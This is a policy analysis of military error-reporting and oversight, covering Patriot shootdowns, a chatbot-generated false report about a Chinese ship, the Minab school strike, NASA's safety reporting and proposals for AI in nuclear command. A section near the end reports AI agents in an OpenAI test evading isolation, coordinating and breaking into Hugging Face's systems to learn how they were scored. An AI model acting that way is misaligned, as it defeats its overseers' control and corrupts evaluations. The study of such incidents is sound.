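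The board also noted that conditions had been unusual, with coalition aircraft making about 41,000 flights while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but here nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, though the rate was higher for flights within a Patriot's reach. At the overall rate, an exercise with 500 friendly flights would have about a 2% chance of producing a shootdown. To detect the problem beforehand, the Army needed records of misclassifications that did not lead to a launch.

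The Army did have such warnings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since its early years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had revealed the classification problem long before the war. The Army had not treated it as urgent. After the shootdowns, a senior air-defence commander asked Hawley to examine how crews worked with the automation. Hawley recommended giving operators a real supervisory role and training them far more thoroughly, since a supervisor who does not understand the system can only accept its output.

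By Hawley's account, the Army was more willing to change equipment and procedures than training, and crews still practised set drills more than judgment. He was assessing the Army's response to his own advice, so he may have judged it harshly, but the pattern fits the quick repairs at NORAD in 1980. Expertise takes years to build and units lose it when people change jobs, whereas new software can be delivered by a set date.

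Another friendly-fire incident, in Kuwait, might show whether the lessons lasted. New Lines Magazine reports that the general consensus blamed a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, but anonymous sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Even if it was a Patriot, its crew was Kuwaiti, so the case would test whether the United States had passed its lessons on to a buyer of the system as well as whether it had learned them itself.

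The two inquiries of 2004 and 2005 are still the best examples here of investigators looking for causes beyond the operator. It helped that the dead included an ally's airmen, which gave a second government a reason to investigate and publish. It also helped that engineers had written the Patriot's criteria as rules, so investigators could judge them too broad.

### The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

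The second case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). That spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated across the military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express, relaying the account of CNN's four sources, armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence.

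They discovered that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That may overstate the danger, since China might have responded with a protest, and people who disclose a close call usually want it taken seriously. But the troops would have boarded a nuclear-armed state's ship because of a false accusation about nuclear weapons.

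Accounts differ on how the chatbot got its information. The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave it classified intercepts and open material, including details from the ship's manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked about intelligence on the manifest, and the chatbot itself combined open sources with secret intercepts in government holdings. The difference affects what needs fixing, because a reviewer could ask to see material the analyst chose but would need a log to see what the chatbot retrieved. If the chatbot did the searching, it was probably a government system, because a public chatbot has no access to secret files. CNN could not establish whether it was a public or a government system.

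The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, describes this as the kind of document that military officials trust. They have some reason to, because a report in the right format used to mean that a trained person had spent time on the evidence, and poor analysis often showed in the writing. A chatbot can produce the format in seconds, whatever the quality of the analysis. The finished report may also have seemed to rest on two independent kinds of evidence, the intercepts and the open sources, when the conclusion about the cargo came from one chatbot.

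Commanders also had reason to be suspicious because nuclear cargoes are so rare that most alarms about them will be false unless the tool is extremely accurate. If analysts checked 2,000 ships, one of which carried weapon components, and the tool wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 20 false alarms. Even if it also flagged the real cargo, only about one alarm in 21 would be correct. After an alarm like this, someone should have rechecked the manifest before any aircraft took off.

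The mistake was caught, but late, and The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts. What prompted them is unknown, and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which checks were applied before the report reached the people planning the operation. It is therefore unclear whether a routine safeguard or luck stopped the boarding.

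CNN's sources also described similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community. They said there was no single set of standards for checking AI output, because agencies use different tools under different rules. Several sources cited by Știrile ProTV said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. The scale of use makes such errors hard to manage informally. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Even if only one prompt in a million led to a serious false report that the user missed, there would be dozens of such reports.

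Four people described the error, but neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command answered CNN's questions. No public account shows whether the analyst's unit filed a report, or whether anyone warned the chatbot's other users or kept the prompts that an inquiry would need.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate both this case and the Minab strike. They also wanted investigators to look for other significant failures that the government had not disclosed. Their letter relies on press reports and does not independently establish the failures, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. It is unclear whether any inspector general has opened an inquiry, and no correction is publicly known.

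In their letter, the senators also criticized the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, the order behind the Biden framework on AI in national security. The framework's requirements have probably lapsed as a result. The senators further objected that the January 2026 AI strategy treated governance as an obstacle.

This error occurred outside the formal nuclear system and was the kind Shanahan had warned about a year earlier. It matters to nuclear warning because officers use the political situation to judge whether an alarm makes sense, as they did with the Thule alarm in 1960. A false intelligence report during a crisis could make a false alarm look plausible.

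### The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early counts of the dead ranged from about 165 to 175. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives a more careful count of 157 people the group identified by name, 123 of them children.

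The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated them, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school had its own website, but American intelligence databases still listed the site as military.

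The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, reports that in 2019 an intelligence analyst identified some of the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The noticing and reporting steps therefore worked almost seven years before the strike, but the sharing step failed. The cause seems to have been the missing connection rather than secrecy, since nobody had to decide to withhold the note.

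This stale entry was a harmless anomaly until the strike, and it would probably have looked trivial to anyone who found it. The same could happen in a warning chain if, for example, an entry listed a civilian rocket site as a missile base. The error would do no harm until someone launched a satellite from the site.

### Whether AI contributed to the strike

The military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps staff choose and rank targets. Military Times reports that the system used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications, and that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

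The reporting does not show that AI chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express states this explicitly, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that people kept the final say over targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the site as a target. EconoTimes is a weaker source than the others, and a person could still have made the final decision after such a recommendation. The retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final call, but this was his opinion, not a finding.

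The people who have described the failure disagree about what went wrong, and their explanations call for different repairs.

| Account | What went wrong | Repair that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Former military officials, to Semafor | People had supplied Maven with old data | Update the database and check its entries |
| Three sources, to CNN | Officials ignored alerts that the intelligence was old | Block a target until somebody has answered the alert |
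| Officials familiar with the inquiry, to Bloomberg | Staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Tell staff what the software does not check, or add the check |

The last two are hard to reconcile. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to verify old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to give such warnings. In that version, staff received no warning and took this to mean that the target was sound, which is automation bias. Perhaps the alerts were in a different platform, or appeared to different people.

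Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a $1.3 billion contract to protect, and former officials who blame people rather than AI may also want to protect a programme they believe in. Still, all the accounts trace the wrong fact to the intelligence records. No AI component is known to have malfunctioned, but reliance on AI probably helped an old human error go undetected. This interpretation depends on leaks, and the inquiry might change it.

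Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects in images correctly only about 60% of the time. But the site at Minab was already recorded as a military target, so a more accurate classifier would have helped only if someone had used it to recheck the site.

The number of targets may matter more. Comparing 1,000 sites with recent images, at an hour each, would take 25 people one 40-hour week. The real work would be harder because the target list kept changing and some sites need more than an hour. A military with time to prepare could still have done the check if commanders had given it staff and priority. Bloomberg's sources mentioned cuts in civilian-protection personnel and an order for an overwhelming opening assault that shortened the time for finalizing targets. Shanahan, who led the original Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for failing to verify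 the intelligence. According to The Decoder, he believes targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

### What became of the Minab inquiry

The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, according to the Associated Press (2026), and Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless tried to claim otherwise, and the preliminary finding of American responsibility became public through a leak, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role, citing the pending investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

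The formal investigation began in March and was expected to take months (Michigan Public, 2026). It was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. That scope was a good sign, since it reached well above the person who entered the coordinates. But the military delayed a separate intelligence review tied to the strike, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

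By October, officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had told some staff that it would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. Timing the report around an election would be suspicious, because the election has no bearing on whether the findings are right. The length of the inquiry is not in itself suspicious, since Britain took 14 months to publish its summary on the Tornado.

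People with access to unpublished findings can still learn from them. Central Command may already have used them to change its procedures, and in October it hosted a symposium on reducing civilian harm. But other commands and allies that use similar tools also need the findings, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have them. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when the report is complete and so could delay handing it over.

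The inquiry will also have to deal with responsibility. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake" and argued that the military had failed to take all feasible precautions. A later, non-binding report by a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. Such findings push inquiries to examine decisions made at senior levels, but the threat of prosecution also gives officials a strong reason to say little.

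Only one specific correction has come to light. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir had built new tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The tools would help if staff had wrongly assumed that the software was already checking. They would help much less if CNN's sources are right that officials ignored the earlier alerts to save time, because officials could ignore the new ones too.

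## Outside scrutiny and protected reporting

The public knows about the false report on the Chinese ship because four people described it to CNN, probably at some risk to their careers. American pilots have had a safer way to tell outsiders about a close call since 1976, when the Aviation Safety Reporting System began. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can fine pilots or suspend their licences.

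### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's, though nobody was keeping the incident secret. The FAA had the information too, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016), a presentation by the programme's director.

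The FAA first tried to collect reports itself, but after six months its 1975 scheme had received none, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said that the regulator could not be the one to receive reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognized its power to punish would stop people trusting the scheme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew a great deal about flying and had no power over anybody's licence, to act as a third party.

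Each report form has a strip for the sender's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days and may telephone the sender for more detail. They remove everything that could identify a person and send back the strip, stamped with the date, as the sender's proof of having reported. NASA then destroys the original and puts a coded version of the more useful reports in a public database. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

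The proof of filing is valuable because of a promise in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will not ask NASA who sent a report or use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record a finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or evidence of incompetence;
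- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days.

A pilot who has strayed off course therefore has a reason to report it even if he thinks nobody noticed, in case someone did. The conditions resemble James Reason's questions about when punishment is fair, but the FAA set them in advance, so a pilot can tell whether they cover him before he reports. The promise covers only the FAA's penalties, not an employer's.

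Many airlines run their own reporting schemes, which NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* presents as a variation on the same model. These schemes can give too much protection. In 2006 one airline's scheme accepted a report about a fatal accident before the FAA knew the cause. An FAA inspector believed that intentional disregard of the rules had contributed to the accident, but the committee reviewing the case disagreed.

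### How often reports lead to repairs

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. These numbers cannot show whether flying is becoming more dangerous, because people choose whether to report and the amount of flying changes. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

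When analysts see a hazard that someone should deal with, they alert the organization responsible, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. They issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 of the 8,846 reports that arrived that month. NASA cannot order anyone to act, and Connell told the Flight Safety Foundation that her staff leave enforcement, correction and follow-up to others.

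The best evidence on how recipients respond to NASA's alerts comes from Connell's figures for 2006 to 2015. NASA sent 2,212 alerts in those years and received 939 responses. In 21% of the responses, the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 11% the recipient had started to. Together, these account for about 300 alerts, or 14% of all those sent. The true share is probably higher, since some recipients may have fixed a problem without replying. In another 15% of responses, the recipient was already dealing with the problem before the alert arrived.

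Recipients disputed the facts in 22% of responses, and in a further 12% they said the alert contained too little information to act on. Anonymity may partly explain this, because nobody can ask the sender a new question once NASA has returned the strip.

The documented fixes are mostly small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that marked closed pavement near a runway and move it closer to the runway's edge. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed aircraft circling a beacon in the wrong direction. Some alerts had wider effects. According to NASA, one about an aircraft's oscillating wings contributed to action by the FAA's certification staff. NASA also says the reports contributed to larger reforms, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight. But NASA runs the programme, and other people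 were also pressing for some of these reforms. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

### Reports that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River with an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates civil accidents, spent a year on the case. In its preliminary report, the NTSB had counted 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

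The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data on these repeated close encounters but did not analyse them adequately or act in time. Local air traffic controllers had also raised concerns about the area. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review the data and act on recommendations in the probable cause. The FAA also pays for the reporting system, so a good supply of reports does not guarantee that the regulator will fix the problem.

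The Army had failed at an earlier step. It had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting, so its safety staff did not know that crews routinely flew above the permitted altitude. The board sent eight of its 50 recommendations to the Army. The board could investigate an Army helicopter because the other aircraft was civil. The services normally investigate accidents that involve only military equipment themselves, and they would also handle a false track on a warning display.

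### What would work in a nuclear command

Anonymity would be the hardest feature to keep. NASA can hide one pilot among about 100,000 reports a year. Suppose a warning squadron has 100 operators, five on each shift. A report that gives the date and time narrows the possible senders to five, and a description of what one console showed may identify the operator. The recipient could remove those details, but engineers would then struggle to find the fault in the system's records. A warning unit would therefore have to rely more than NASA does on a promise not to punish people who report.

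The military can make such promises. The Navy did so informally when it congratulated sailors for stopping flight operations, and the Air Force has an aircrew reporting scheme that protects identities. Such promises are harder for a nuclear commander because he may need to suspend an operator who has just admitted a serious lapse. He could do that without a reprimand and restore the operator after retraining. But operators who have seen careers damaged by a test score of 95% may still see the suspension as a punishment.

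Federal law forbids reprisals against service members who take concerns to Congress or an inspector general. This protects an airman who reports that his unit falsifies its inspections, but it gives no amnesty to one who admits that he dismissed an alert without reading it. Many near-misses come to light only through such admissions.

Secrecy rules out a public database, but a classified one could serve crews and engineers using the same equipment. A voluntary reporting scheme could run alongside the flagword system, as NASA's runs alongside mandatory aviation reporting. For an AI component, the scheme would have to accept reports from contractors' engineers as well as crews. An engineer at SciTec or Northrop Grumman might be the first to notice that an update had made a filter worse, and could fear that reporting it would endanger his job and his company's contract.

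No neutral body is available to receive the reports. The Air Force Safety Center has the right clearances and expertise, but it belongs to one of the services whose conduct the reports would describe. Strategic Command uses the warnings and could be blamed for a bad one. A suitable body would need cleared staff who understand warning systems, and it could not have authority over the reporters' careers or responsibility for buying the equipment. Congress could create one, perhaps by adding to the duties of an existing body, but each candidate would need a change in the law or in its independence.

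### The bodies that come closest

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up the Joint Safety Council in June 2022, after an independent commission on military aircraft accidents recommended it. According to Defense One's *Can a New Aviation Safety Office Avoid Its Predecessors' Mistakes?* (2022), accidents killed 224 pilots and crew between 2013 and 2020, and the commission partly blamed senior leaders for paying too little attention to safety. The services also reported crashes in different ways, which made trends hard to see.

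The U.S. Code's *Joint Safety Council* section requires the council to check whether a service's corrective action is effective, starting within a year of the service identifying the action. Earlier efforts to correct nuclear faults lacked this power, and GAO was still asking for better monitoring of this kind six years after the 2014 nuclear reviews. But the law focuses on mishaps and mentions aircraft, ground vehicles and ships, not nuclear weapons or warning systems. The services' safety directors sit on the council, its members serve at the will of whoever appointed them, and the deputy defense secretary must approve its decisions.

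The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is more independent. The president appoints its five members from civilian life with the Senate's consent (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023). Its powers, set out in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, are well suited to studying near-misses. The board must investigate any event or practice that "may adversely affect" public health and safety, even if it has caused no damage. It must also determine whether the event is related to others at different sites, and it can subpoena witnesses and documents.

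These powers apply at the Energy Department's nuclear sites, such as the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The law excludes the safety of atomic weapons themselves from the board's work, and the board has no authority over Air Force bases or warning centres. If Congress wanted a neutral body to receive reports, this board's rules would be a better starting point than the council's, though its staff would need different expertise to judge a missile-warning filter.

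The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate the warning chain, and examined its ground radars in the classified 2016 evaluation. The defense secretary may stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans, intelligence or other serious national security matters, but Congress must then be told. The inspector general's position also became less secure in January 2025, when President Trump removed the incumbent along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. That September, Defense Secretary Hegseth told a meeting of senior officers that there would be "no more anonymous complaints." He was attacking the services' complaint systems in general and did not mention nuclear safety, but an operator deciding whether to report an error could easily take the remark as a warning.

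The inquiries of 1980 and 1981 into NORAD's false alerts and the Drell panel on weapon safety show what GAO and congressional committees can achieve as outsiders. GAO can demand records from the Pentagon, with exceptions for some intelligence activities. Committees can issue subpoenas and are the only outsiders discussed here that can also withhold money. But such inquiries usually start only after an event becomes known.

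| Body | Does its remit include the warning chain? | Can it demand evidence? | Can it require a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Safety Council | Not by name | Yes, from Pentagon databases | It can issue rules, if the deputy secretary approves |
| Pentagon inspector general | Yes, unless the secretary blocks an inquiry | Yes | No |
| GAO | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for intelligence | No |
| Congressional committees | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | Through Congress, by law or by withholding money |
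| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | No | Yes, about Energy Department sites | No, but the energy secretary must answer its recommendations |

### The cuts to the test office

Independent testing could find an AI component's errors before a crew has to report them. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because legislators did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. Its director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, and assesses whether major systems work under realistic conditions before full production.

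In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He also ended its contractor support, which had supplied much of its statistical expertise. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. There was some overlap, since each service has its own test agency, but those agencies answer to the service that wants the system. The Drell panel criticized the same arrangement in the groups that reviewed weapon safety.

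The effect on AI is hard to measure, because no public list shows which AI tests the office dropped or never began. The cuts came soon after the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems in December 2024. Such tests need more statistical work than most, so an office with half the staff and no contractors can test fewer systems.

The office may never have scrutinised the false-track filter, because it concentrates on major programmes costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the filter is a small one. A component's price is a poor guide to the danger it poses in a warning chain, as NORAD's 46-cent chip showed in 1980.

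### Investigating from an AI system's own records

An incident in July 2026 suggests what outsiders could do with good records. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' logs and published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident.

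The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was being scored, rather than to steal the answers. No witness could have supplied these figures, because nobody had watched all this happen. The findings also went well beyond blaming whoever had set up the test.

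METR could investigate the agents because OpenAI had kept their messages and written reasoning and gave METR access, though what a model writes about its reasons may not be what drove it. A classifier in a warning system would be harder to investigate because it leaves only numbers, and only if someone has stored them. A warning command could also keep records and give a cleared outside group access to them, and it would be wiser to agree on the terms before an error than afterwards.

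### Proposals for AI in nuclear command

In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, gathered 30 officials and experts to discuss AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the federation's account of the meeting, concluded that there was no known American guidance or set of measures for deciding where to use AI in NC3. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, paid for the meeting.

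A later memorandum, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, proposes that five bodies, including Strategic Command and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, fill the gap by writing a common framework for judging risk. Testers would measure how often an AI model produces false content, using data close to real conditions. They would also attack the model to find its weaknesses, and check whether operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure trust it too much. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the framework together with Strategic Command.

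The framework would mainly improve the noticing step. Its best idea is to test the software with tired operators, because automation bias does not show up when engineers test the software by itself. The later steps would stay as they are, since the memorandum does not propose a system for reporting errors once the software is in use. The memorandum also makes two bodies responsible for applying the framework: the command that will use the software and an office that exists partly to spread AI through the department. The Drell panel's advice to bring in "red teams" with no stake in the weapon would apply here too.

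A risk-based framework also depends on the risk level it assigns to early warning. Some participants in the 2025 workshop considered early warning a low-stakes use, apparently thinking of older software that merges data by fixed rules. The memorandum treats it as high-stakes. That view is more convincing for machine learning, because a wrong classification in early warning can affect every later judgment. If early warning were treated as low-stakes, a missile-warning filter might get the lightest review.

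*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a second meeting, held in February 2026 with more than 60 participants. The organizers offered options for discussion, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse. One was to build regular channels between the government, AI developers, national laboratories, military operators and outside experts, including ways to report incidents. This would address the reporting and sharing steps, and it could alert people using one company's model to a failure in another's. Experience with NASA's system suggests that people would not use such a channel if the recipient could punish them or cancel their employer's contract.

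In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Like the Biden–Xi agreement, the policy does not cover the warnings on which a president bases those decisions. The act also created a category of "major mishap incident", with an investigator of at least two-star rank, a goal of finishing within a year, and briefings to Congress every 90 days if the inquiry runs late. These rules would strengthen the investigating step, and would have suited the long inquiry into the Minab strike. But an incident qualifies only if it causes at least $500 million in damage or loss, which excludes every near-miss that ends harmlessly.

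The defence act for fiscal year 2026 went further on testing. It ordered the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models and write a department-wide framework by 2027. That could help the department notice errors and, if the team tests each new version, correct them. Warning software would benefit most if the framework required commands to record errors during use and report them to someone outside the programme.

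In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution asking for states' views on military AI in general. A year later it adopted another on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which urges nuclear states to maintain human control of these systems and publish their policies on it. The United States and Russia voted against the second resolution. It is not binding, and it deals more with control over decisions than with learning from errors, but published policies would give legislators and journalists a standard to hold officials to.

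The 1971 agreement, under which Washington and Moscow notify each other of threatening detections, is a more practical precedent. The two governments could extend it to cover the cause of a false detection, once known, including whether an AI component was involved.
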